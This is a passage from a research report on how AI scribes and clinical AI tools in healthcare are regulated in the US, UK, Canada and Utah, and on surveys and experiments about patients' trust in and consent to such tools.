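In the United States, the federal privacy law HIPAA limits what hospitals and their suppliers may do with recordings and notes. State law governs the recording itself. Many states require only one participant's consent, but California requires everyone's. The Hawaiian group asked every patient for verbal consent and documented it in the note. In England, Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that clinicians do not need explicit consent to use a scribe for a patient's own care, although NHS organisations must be open about its use and comply with data protection law.

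Some American states also require disclosure of AI. California makes clinics tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their health, and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed professional has reviewed are exempt, as are those about scheduling or billing. Texas has required health care providers since January 2026 to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. Disclosure lets patients ask questions. Ontario's auditor general was hoarse on a day when her doctor used an AI scribe, and she asked the doctor to look at the transcript afterwards (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026), which most patients would probably not know to do.

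England requires both suppliers and users of scribes to consider what could go wrong, which American law generally does not. Bird & Bird, a law firm that advises scribe suppliers, explains that two NHS standards apply to health software whether or not it is a device. DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess the safety of its product, and DCB0160 requires the NHS organisation using it to keep its own safety case, hazard log and monitoring plan. But the supplier and the buyer do this work themselves, and a small practice may have nobody able to challenge the supplier's assessment.

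NHS England also runs a registry of scribe suppliers. To join, a company must complete an assessment of areas such as clinical safety and data protection, provide evidence of benefit in NHS care, and explain how it monitors performance. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks that the paperwork is complete but does not endorse any product. Each hospital remains responsible for its own choice. Bird & Bird writes that suppliers will generally have to register their product as a medical device to be listed, but also that registration is necessary only "where applicable". After MHRA's July guidance, the second statement seems safer to rely on.

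Hospital governance can be stronger than any of these rules. Researchers at Wisconsin built a system that checks documentation patterns every two weeks and prompts an investigation if they drift. Such checks are useful because, as Afshar and Baumann point out, the supplier can update the scribe without notice, so the tool in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. A university hospital with its own statisticians can watch for these changes, but few family practices could.

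Liability gives clinicians, hospitals and suppliers a reason to be careful, but it mostly takes effect after a patient has been harmed. A clinician who signs a false note may be held responsible for it, and the patient might also sue the hospital or the supplier. The law firm Bird & Bird calls liability for AI in the NHS "complex and largely uncharted". The patient would have to show that the note was wrong and that the error caused the injury, perhaps long after the hospital had deleted the recording.

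### When buyers do the checking

A buyer's checks can fail badly. Ontario's purchasing agency, which ran the test of 20 scribes, approved all of them despite the fabricated referrals and wrong drugs. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) explains how that could happen. Note accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a supplier's presence in Ontario was worth 159. The agency also approved five suppliers that had not submitted the required privacy and security risk assessments.

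Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objects that the test involved scribes from 2024, that the industry has known about hallucinations for years, and that every serious user expects a clinician to review the notes. He is probably right that newer products make fewer mistakes, and the test does not show how the same products would perform today. But his argument relies entirely on clinicians to catch the mistakes. It also does not justify the scoring, under which a supplier could have received no points for accuracy and lost less than 4% of the total. The agency has agreed to set minimum scores in future, but disagreed with the auditor's recommendation to give accuracy, bias and security more weight.

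British buyers have had trouble establishing even a product's legal status. *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* reports a November 2025 search that found 118 scribes on sale to British clinicians. Only nine claimed to be Class I medical devices, and the researchers could confirm only six of those on the MHRA's register. Most suppliers (88) published a data protection statement, but they rarely offered evidence such as a formal privacy assessment.

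Many of the products with no device claim may have been outside device law all along under MHRA's 2026 guidance, although the missing claims looked like widespread neglect of the law under NHS England's position at the time. The new guidance does not explain the three products that claimed to be devices but could not be found with certainty. The NHS registry, which opened after the researchers collected their data, may since have made checking easier. The researchers examined suppliers' claims and did not test whether the scribes wrote accurate notes.

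Neither the registry nor the American rulebook requires an independent body to run such a test before a scribe goes on sale. The test need not be elaborate, since Ontario's evaluators found serious faults using two simulated consultations, and the Davis physicians took a median of 38 seconds to enter their ratings of a draft. A shared set of recordings, with different accents and some complicated medication histories, would let hospitals compare products before buying. Testers would have to repeat the test after major updates and keep some recordings secret so that suppliers could not tune their products to pass.

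The other large gap is incident reporting, because British device law does not require makers of non-device scribes to report incidents. A hospital that discovers a dangerous pattern can tell its supplier, and the supplier can fix it, without other hospitals learning that their patients were at risk. Until someone collects incident reports across hospitals, a low number of known injuries will be weak evidence that scribes are safe.

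## How do tools move from peripheral uses into diagnosis and treatment?

A product that starts with paperwork can move into clinical work as its maker adds features until its purpose becomes medical, perhaps without anyone outside the company reviewing the change. Alternatively, the maker can ask a regulator for permission to perform one limited clinical task. Three American schemes show what regulators have wanted to see before granting that permission.

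### Adding features

A scribe could easily grow into a clinical tool, because it already has the conversation, the patient's record and the doctor's attention. It might begin by reminding the doctor that a patient with diabetes has had no blood sugar test this year. An update could make it suggest the test, and a later one could make it prepare the order for the doctor to sign. Each change saves a few clicks, but by the end the software influences what care the patient gets. In Britain the suggestion would probably make the scribe a device, as in MHRA's "insights" example. In the United States the maker might conclude, without having to ask FDA, that the suggestion meets the four criteria for decision support.

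The hospital may not re-evaluate the tool either, since its staff have already evaluated it for writing notes. Doctors who have found the tool's notes reliable may also be inclined to accept its suggestions.

Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, has moved towards clinical work more openly. In 2024 it added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations. The company told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission. In July 2026, FDA (2026) admitted Dexcom to a pilot with the company's Glucose Health Program, which includes AI analysis and is meant to help screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes. Screening is a medical purpose, but FDA does not say whether the program uses the 2024 feature, so the case shows only that the company expanded into screening. The sensor was also a medical device from the start, which makes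 Dexcom an imperfect model for a scribe maker.

Many companies seem to be waiting before they move from peripheral uses into diagnosis and treatment. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most makers of generative AI tools are avoiding areas FDA regulates and concentrating on areas such as administration until the agency explains what it will require. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said.

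### UpDoc and the fixed dosing rule

UpDoc is a prescription phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, 85 days after receiving the submission. The company did not announce the clearance until June 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the company describes the app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models".

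The clinician first chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing or talking to the app. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose, so the same readings under the same plan always produce the same dose.

The clearance summary from FDA (2025) describes further limits. A dose can change by no more than 20% at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit, and repeated reductions trigger a clinician review. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

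The language model's role is therefore small, but its errors could still cause harm. If it recorded a spoken reading of 180 as 118 and the patient did not notice, the algorithm would calculate the wrong dose. The 20% limit would prevent some of the harm.

UpDoc did no clinical testing for the submission. It compared the app with d-Nav, an insulin dose calculator that FDA had already cleared, and supplied software documentation, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* traces the product to a randomised trial that UpDoc's founders led at Stanford and published in 2023, but FDA's summary does not list the trial as evidence. Clearance without outcome data is common. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) reports a study that found evaluations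 of patient outcomes for only three of more than 1,300 cleared AI devices.

FDA also approved a plan in which the maker had to specify later changes to UpDoc in advance. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc may add languages, new insulins and even carbohydrate counting without another submission, as long as the dosing logic stays the same and the updated software passes tests that the company and FDA have already agreed on.

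It is less clear what the clearance means for language models. FDA's documents refer to a "Conversation Service" and never mention a language model. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device that uses generative AI. That seems to contradict UpDoc's announcement, unless FDA regards the app as a dose calculator that collects data through conversation. Either way, FDA has not cleared a language model to choose an insulin dose. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, noted that UpDoc was only entering its first health systems in June, so there was little experience of ordinary use to judge it by.

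### TEMPO and evidence after release

FDA announced the TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) pilot in December 2025. The pilot lets selected makers offer digital health devices without premarket authorisation while they collect data on how patients fare. It works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare programme that pays for measurable improvements in chronic disease instead of individual services. FDA plans to choose up to about ten makers in each of four clinical areas.

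One of them is Limbic, whose voice agent, Unpacked, provides treatment from the first call, with no earlier administrative stage. It delivers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone to Medicare patients with clinically significant depression or anxiety. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*, a clinician oversees the treatment, and Limbic will gather data on outcomes, safety and use to support a later application to FDA.

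Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* infers from Limbic's admission to the pilot that FDA considered the existing clinical evidence sufficient to put the product on the market. That is plausible, but admission does not establish that the therapy works. FDA chose its first participant only in July 2026, so it is too early for results.

TEMPO already accepts less certainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, an approach FDA raised in its August discussion paper. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) argues for this approach because a study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, and a small company must pay for it before earning any revenue. Both points are fair, but monitoring detects a failure only after the device has treated someone, and a depressed patient whom the software misunderstands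 may stop answering the phone.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot is the closest of the three to the proposal to start with peripheral uses, because its supporters describe a clinical decision as paperwork. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* calls routine prescription renewals "administrative work" that slows down clinics. Doctronic, the company running the pilot, called them an "ideal starting point" in its application and suggested that they deserved less regulatory scrutiny. But renewing a prescription means deciding that a treatment should continue. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the state's medical licensing board, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026) that he often finds a patient's situation has changed after six months. A blood thinner that was safe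 in January can be dangerous in July if the patient has developed a stomach ulcer.

The pilot began in January 2026 under a state programme that temporarily waives rules for AI companies. The system may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The patient proves who they are and photographs the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms and recent tests, and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician's review.

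Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) reduces the physicians' role in stages. The state has since arranged a second renewal pilot with another company, Legion Health, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gives it explicit pass marks:

| Stage | Physician's review | Agreement required of Doctronic | Agreement required of Legion |
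|---|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy receives the prescription | Measured, but no pass mark | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Measured, but no pass mark | Over 99% |
| After that | A monthly sample, 5–10% for Doctronic | Measured, but no pass mark | Monthly sampling continues |

Doctronic's stages are based on the number of patients, and Legion's on the number of requests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes looser review in Doctronic's second stage, when the company would check only 10% of cases.

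Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in the first stage. During the first five months, its software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of the software's refusals and thought the rest were too cautious.

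The 97% figure is generous because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could raise the score but never lower it. Both physicians also judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient failed to mention an ulcer, the software and both physicians could agree and all be wrong. In May the state considered whether to require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The physicians work for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. Neither 91% nor 97% would meet Legion's standard, although the two pilots may measure agreement differently.

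The state's update at about three months recorded no serious safety incidents. It also reported Doctronic's own analyses, which rated the disagreements between software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The state had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later stages.

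The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot in April, in a letter that 11 of its 14 members signed. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect. The American College of Physicians (2026) called for stronger safeguards, and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension. Utah Department of Commerce officials refused in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still approving every renewal. They have since set up a joint working group with the board, and the state has removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

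The federal position remains unsettled. Doctronic considers its software part of medical practice, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The state's waiver does not exempt the company from federal law.

### Whether earlier use counted as evidence

In none of these three cases is there evidence that a regulator counted a record of safe peripheral use in a product's favour.

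UpDoc relied on its similarity to an earlier clinical device, called a predicate. A scribe that is not a device could not have been the predicate, because a predicate must itself be a device. The scribe's maker might use years of accurate transcripts to show that the speech recognition works, but the transcripts would not show that a dose was safe. In TEMPO, the new data come from patients using the clinical function itself. FDA's announcement about Dexcom does not mention the earlier wellness feature.

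Doctronic came closest to using its track record as evidence. In its application, it noted that its free health chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats since 2023 and cited a study of 500 urgent-care cases. In that study, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Company scientists wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the data impressed Utah's Department of Commerce, so they may well have helped Doctronic get into the programme.

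But those data are a poor example of experience with peripheral uses. Fourteen million chats show that people used the chatbot, but not what happened to them afterwards. The study tested the clinical tasks of diagnosis and treatment, not renewals. Utah therefore had to collect evidence on renewals from the beginning, with real patients. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks the state should have demanded that evidence before the launch.

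Doctronic benefited from its earlier products. It already had software that could interview patients and a telehealth service with more than 100 physicians in Utah, who could take over difficult cases. This gives some support to the premise that organisations learn from easier uses, though Doctronic's earlier work included medical consultations as well as general information.

### Drift and staged expansion

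The best argument for staged expansion is the comparison with a feature that arrives in a routine update. Utah knows what Doctronic's software is doing, receives monthly reports and can cancel the pilot. Physicians see the first decisions before patients can act on them. If an AI scribe started suggesting tests in such an update, quite possibly nobody would count how often doctors disagreed. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, calls the pilot a "measured step" with meaningful safeguards.

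Small stages still provide less evidence than they seem to. The first 250 patients are spread over about 190 drugs, so Doctronic could enter the second stage before a physician has reviewed any renewals of some drugs. The early stages could also miss rare errors. If the software made a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there would be a 78% chance of seeing none in 250 cases and a 29% chance of seeing none in 1,250. Physicians would then have to find the mistake in the later random samples, which cover at most a tenth of the cases.

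Other states may allow medical AI before this question is answered. Texas and Wyoming already waive rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. A company could expand into several states based on a pilot that has not yet tested the software without a physician's approval.

A system can also change during a staged programme. After physicians found many refusals too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The company also hopes to add injectable drugs once it has shown that the system is safe. Both changes might help patients, but the earlier results would not cover the retuned system or the new drugs. UpDoc's change plan addresses this by specifying the tests that each kind of update must pass. Utah's agreement requires the state's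 written approval for changes to the company's proposal, but it does not explicitly require physicians to review another 250 patients' renewals after the system is retuned. A less cautious system could therefore move to the next stage based on reviews of a more cautious one.

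## Do patients accept AI more readily in peripheral tasks?

When researchers ask the same people about different tasks, more of them accept AI for paperwork than for diagnosis or treatment. The size of the difference depends heavily on the question asked, and acceptance can depend more on whether a person checks the AI's work than on the task. Most patients who have had a visit with an AI scribe are content with it, but many may know little about what they agreed to.

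### Comparing tasks

The Health Foundation, a British charity, surveyed 8,000 people in the UK in the late summer of 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). More people supported AI for administration than for patient care, but each had majority support. For administrative purposes "like sending letters or planning staff rotas", 66% supported AI and 24% did not. For patient care "like diagnosing illness and recommending treatment", 54% supported it and 33% did not. The difference had been smaller a year earlier, when 61% supported administrative uses and the same 54% supported clinical ones.

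The examples in the question probably influenced the answers. Letters and staff rotas are among the most harmless parts of hospital administration. If the Health Foundation had mentioned software that helps an insurer decide whose care to pay for, support for administrative AI would presumably have been lower.

A smaller American study found a much wider gap. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* (Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone, a New York health system, who said they had had a visit with an AI scribe. Of these, 63% were comfortable with the technology for writing routine notes, but only 43% with its help on treatment plans and 30% with its help on diagnosis. Someone might well support AI diagnosis in the health service but feel uneasy about a device in the consulting room that listens and then suggests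 what is wrong with them.

*Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a focus group study, asked participants to rate their comfort with five scenarios from 1 to 5:

| Scenario | Average comfort |
|---|---|
| AI scribe | 4.24 |
| AI review of radiology images | 4.00 |
| Decision support for the doctor | 3.94 |
| AI messages through the patient portal | 3.68 |
| AI-generated human who explains a new diagnosis | 1.68 |

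Patients were most comfortable with the AI scribe, but AI that reads scans was close behind and scored higher than AI that writes to patients. Comfort fell as human contact decreased, which does not match the division between peripheral and clinical tasks. A booking agent that replaces a receptionist is a peripheral use, yet patients might like it less than software that helps a radiologist behind the scenes.

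### The value of a human check

The Health Foundation tested the effect of human review directly in its previous survey, for *AI in health care* (2024). It asked roughly 7,200 people whether they would be happy for the NHS to use AI in six situations. It told half of them that staff would check the AI's decisions, and the other half that staff were not intended to. The figures below are the percentage who would be happy minus the percentage who would not.

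| Task | Staff check the result | Staff do not check |
|---|---|---|
| Writing letters about appointments and test results | +39 | +2 |
| Choosing a medicine or treatment | +15 | −40 |

Support depended heavily on both the task and whether a human checked the AI's work. Without a check, support fell by 37 points for AI-written letters and by 55 for AI treatment choices. People were more willing to let AI choose their medicine with a check than to let it write their letters without one. By 2025 the drop was slightly smaller, but people still clearly preferred human involvement.

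AI scribes are popular partly because a doctor is supposed to review the note. In the 2024 survey, recording appointment notes scored +36 when the question included this check. If busy doctors sign drafts unread, patients get something closer to the unchecked version, which they like much less, and they can't easily find out.

The wording of a question can also change how much people seem to want AI involved in diagnosis. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) asked patients to assume that AI was about as accurate as doctors. Under that assumption, 73% wanted AI and doctors to diagnose together with the doctor making the final decision, and only 7% wanted doctors to work alone. In an American survey of 524 adults, *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*,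 63% most trusted a diagnosis the doctor made without AI. The surveys covered different populations, and the first asked about preference while the second asked about trust. But the first also removed one of the main reasons for rejecting AI by telling patients to assume it was accurate.

### Hospital patients in 43 countries

Busch and colleagues' survey is by far the largest of patients rather than the general public. Staff at 74 hospitals collected 13,806 usable questionnaires between February and November 2023, about half of them in radiology departments. The patients rated their confidence or trust on a five-point scale from "very little" to "very much", and the percentages below combine the top two answers:

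- 48.5% were confident that AI could improve healthcare.
- 43.6% trusted AI to give accurate information about their diagnosis.
- 41.8% trusted it to give accurate information about their response to therapy.

On diagnosis, 38% of patients chose the middle answer and only 19% chose "little" or "very little", so these figures do not mean that most patients distrusted AI. The survey had no questions about administration or note-taking, so it cannot show whether patients prefer AI in peripheral tasks. Patients' trust in AI for their own diagnosis and treatment was only slightly lower than their confidence in AI for healthcare in general.

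Patients were more willing to accept AI than to trust it. About 59% felt positive about AI analysing X-rays, 55% about AI diagnosing cancer and 68% about doctors using AI as a second opinion. The questions described the software as "certified", which may have raised these figures. Even so, some patients seem willing to have AI analyse their scans without much trust in its results, perhaps because they expect a doctor to look at the scans too.

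Patients' acceptance of AI depended on how serious the illness was. Asked how far AI should be used, 11% rejected it for any disease, 28% would accept it only for minor illnesses such as colds, 27% would accept it for illnesses up to moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% would also accept it for severe ones such as cancer. Patients' own health mattered even more. Some 56% of those in very poor health had a negative view of AI in medicine, compared with 7% of those in very good health, so the patients who might need clinical AI most seem to be the hardest to persuade. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of care may explain part of this difference.

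The survey used a convenience sample of people who were in hospital and willing to fill in a form, so it does not represent any country's patients. It is also three years old, and 72% of respondents said they had little or no knowledge of AI.

### Risk and the source of advice

People might accept AI in peripheral tasks simply because less can go wrong. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg tested a related idea in an experiment with 1,502 American adults in July 2025. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

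Each participant read advice that supposedly came from a licensed human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. In a low-risk scenario, someone trying to lower their cholesterol asked whether to eat eggs. In a high-risk one, someone with chest discomfort asked whether to go to the emergency room. The researchers also varied whether the advice was what most people would expect. For chest discomfort, the expected advice was to seek emergency care at once, and the surprising advice was to treat acid reflux because a heart attack was unlikely.

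On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. The human nurse's lead did not change significantly in the chest pain scenario, although it should have grown if people accepted AI only when little was at stake. The same was true when participants were asked whether the person should follow the advice.

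Higher risk instead made participants more suspicious of surprising advice, regardless of its source. The credibility gap between expected and surprising advice was 0.20 points in the egg case and 0.48 in the chest pain case.

The experiment had only one scenario at each level of risk, and participants judged advice to a fictional person. It also did not compare peripheral tasks with clinical ones, since advice about eggs is still health advice. But it casts some doubt on whether people prefer AI in paperwork mainly because the risk is low. The continued presence of a doctor may explain more of that preference.

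Another experiment suggests that using AI even for administration slightly lowers people's opinion of a doctor. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 American adults saw fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some did not mention AI, and the others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

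| Advertisement | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

Doctors whose advertisements mentioned using AI only for administration scored significantly lower than those whose advertisements did not mention AI. They scored slightly higher than doctors who advertised clinical use, but those differences could be due to chance. All the effects were modest. Few patients learn about an AI scribe from an advertisement, and a doctor they have known for years might lose nothing by mentioning one.

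The design may also explain why the task mattered less here than in the surveys. The Health Foundation asked each person about both paperwork and patient care, which prompts them to compare the two. Each of Reis and colleagues' participants saw only one kind of advertisement and reacted mainly to the mention of AI. In ordinary life, a patient who hears that the clinic "uses AI" may react similarly, without working out which task the AI does.

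### Before and after meeting a scribe

*Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025) surveyed primary care patients at UC Davis in early 2024, before the health system introduced AI scribes. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed people in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic. *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes* (Shah, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these surveys, covered Stanford patients whose doctor had just used a scribe.

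| | UC Davis | Fracture clinic | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before scribes arrived | Before the appointment | After a visit with a scribe |
| Replies | 1,893 of 9,171 (21%) | 55 volunteers | 2,202; response rate unknown |
| Question | Effect of a scribe on the visit | Likelihood of opting in | Use of a scribe at the next visit |
| In favour | 48% | 48% | 74% |
| Neutral | 33% | 28% | Not offered |
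| Against | 19% | 24% | 19% |

Support for scribes is 26 points higher at Stanford than at Davis, but the share of patients against them is the same. Davis patients could give a neutral answer, while Stanford patients could only say whether they would like a scribe next time or leave the question blank, as 7.5% did. Much of the gap could therefore come from Stanford patients with no strong opinion who picked the more agreeable answer, rather than from experience with scribes. To find out whether experience changes patients' minds, researchers would have to ask the same patients the same question before and after a visit with a scribe.

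The Stanford survey also went only to patients whose visit had included the scribe, so it left out anyone who had refused it. Its questions used the phrase "the secure recording AI tool", which addresses one of patients' main worries before they can raise it. About 60% of respondents were 70 or older. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people who like technology may have been more likely to respond. The 70% who found the scribe helpful are still good evidence that many older patients do not mind it.

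The Davis sample was skewed too. About 87% of respondents were over 50, while 45% of the clinic's patients were 50 or older, and 69% of respondents were white, compared with 37% of patients. The invitation went out by email and only in English. It described a device like a mobile phone that "listens to the conversation and automatically creates notes", and said that the physician would review them. The description did not explain where the recording would go.

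The scribe appealed to these patients mostly because they wanted the doctor's attention. In nearly a quarter of the comments on current note-taking, patients complained that typing made the visit impersonal, and 42% of the comments on a scribe's benefits mentioned better human contact. Patients' main concerns were the accuracy of notes (39% of comments about concerns) and privacy (15%).

At the fracture clinic, 12 of the 54 people who answered the main questions did not want AI used at all. Fewer than half had heard of AI scribes, and those who had were no more willing to accept one, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Opposition was strongest among people aged 60 or over, whereas at Davis the youngest adults were the most sceptical. The clinic survey included 21 older patients and the Davis survey 64 young adults, so neither pattern should guide a hospital's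 policy.

### What patients knew when they agreed

Lawrence and colleagues also studied how the level of detail in an explanation affects consent. They recruited 103 patients through Dscout, a research recruitment app, and paid them $30 for an hour-long survey. With a brief explanation of the scribe, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the recording. When the explanation also covered the AI features, data storage and the involvement of a company, only 57 (55.3%) agreed.

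The study does not show which detail put people off, because the longer text included all of them. Other answers suggest that concerns about the data and the company played a part. About 59% did not want the scribe's maker to have their data, and 101 of the 103 thought it was important to know who could access the recordings. One patient was "pretty uncomfortable with a for-profit AI company having access" to the recordings.

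The study's design could have exaggerated the effect. Patients were responding to sample wording in a survey, so refusing had no consequences. Asking the same people again with extra details may also have led them to see those details as a reason to refuse. More than four-fifths had a college degree or postgraduate education, and all took part in English, so the figures might differ for other patients.

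Refusals are far rarer in real clinics. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused a scribe after seeing a sign or hearing a short explanation. The difference is probably partly because those patients were told so little, and partly because refusing is awkward. As one physician in the New York study asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A low refusal rate therefore shows that a clinic can use scribes without much resistance, but it is poor evidence that patients understand or approve of the arrangement.

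Agreeing with little information can be reasonable, since patients let doctors make many technical choices for them. Several patients in this study said they agreed because they trusted their doctor. But that trust can rest on a mistaken belief about who has checked the tool. One patient assumed that the hospital would use only technology that it had "tested rigorously" and that its board and lawyers had approved. This assumption is not always safe, because Ontario's purchasing agency approved scribes that had recorded the wrong drugs. A patient who relied on it might feel deceived on learning the truth, and could blame the doctor more than the software company. When Lawrence and colleagues asked who was responsible for medical errors linked to the scribe, 64% of patients named physicians and 24% named the maker.

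Consent to a scribe also depends on what is being discussed. In a routine examination, 63% of the New York patients would not have changed what they said, but 35% would have been more guarded about mental health, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. A regional survey by NHS North East and North Cumbria found strong support for AI that assists staff with administration and diagnosis, but wide opposition to it in mental health, end-of-life care and children's medicine. If a patient hides drug use because of the recording, the doctor is less well informed, and comparing the draft with the transcript would not reveal the omission because the patient never mentioned the drug use.

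Telling patients more would make their acceptance better informed, but it takes time. Spending an extra 45 seconds explaining the scribe to each of 20 patients would use up the 15 minutes a day that scribes typically save. Lawrence and colleagues recommend sending the details before the visit and confirming consent in the room. Most people seem to want some notice. In the Health Foundation's 2024 survey, 54% wanted patients to be told when AI had written an appointment letter, and 73% when it had helped choose a treatment.

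### When people like inaccurate answers

Even a well-informed patient who is happy with an AI tool may be a poor judge of its work. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answer 150 health questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer questions from the public. Four physicians rated 56% of the AI answers as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate.

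In a series of experiments with 300 members of the public, participants guessed whether an answer came from AI or a doctor and were right about half the time, no better than chance. In another experiment, participants rated answers without knowing the source. The last two columns below are averages on a five-point scale.

| Answer | Rated valid | Trustworthiness | Willingness to follow the advice |
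|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People thus rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) overstates this result when its headline adds "even when it's wrong". The participants were not patients, and the less accurate AI answers scored only slightly higher than the doctors', a difference that was not statistically significant.

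An answer could be labelled "low accuracy" even if most of the physicians were merely unsure about it. Those physicians also knew that AI had written the answers, and a further test suggested that this made them harsher. Physicians who did not know the source rated the AI and doctors' answers about equally. Some of the "low accuracy" answers may therefore have been reasonable, but matching the doctors' answers was not a demanding standard, because those were often hurried and full of typing errors. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but their remaining mistakes may be just as hard for a patient to spot.

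People can also be too harsh on AI when they know it is involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave 2,280 participants identical medical advice labelled with different sources in an earlier study, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Participants rated the advice less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI had produced it, even with a doctor's help.

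Patients whose clinicians use an AI scribe have even less information to judge it by than these participants did, because they mostly experience the visit rather than the note. Patients at Stanford could read the finished note online, but Shah and colleagues did not ask them whether they thought it was accurate.

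## Does good experience with a peripheral tool raise trust in higher-stakes AI?

No healthcare study appears to have directly tested whether good experience with a peripheral tool raises trust in higher-stakes AI, although the claim about trust depends on it. People who use AI more often tend to object less to its use in medicine, but that could be true even if using AI had no effect on their trust. Laboratory experiments show that trust can spread from one automated task to another, though probably less readily to harder tasks. For many patients, trust in AI seems to come mostly from the doctor who uses it.

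### What would count as an answer

A good test would compare patients who differ only in whether they have encountered a peripheral tool. Researchers could randomly choose which clinics get an AI scribe first. A few months later, they could ask patients at all the clinics whether they would trust an AI system to read their scans, or offer them such a system and count how many accept. Without random assignment, the patients who encountered the scribe might be those who already liked AI.

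The Wisconsin scribe trial came close to this design. Because it started in stages, for several weeks some patients saw a doctor with a scribe while others saw a doctor still waiting for one. Asking both groups one question about AI diagnosis could have given a first answer. Researchers would need about 1,600 replies from each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of patients who would accept an AI diagnosis, and more if patients of the same doctor tend to think alike.

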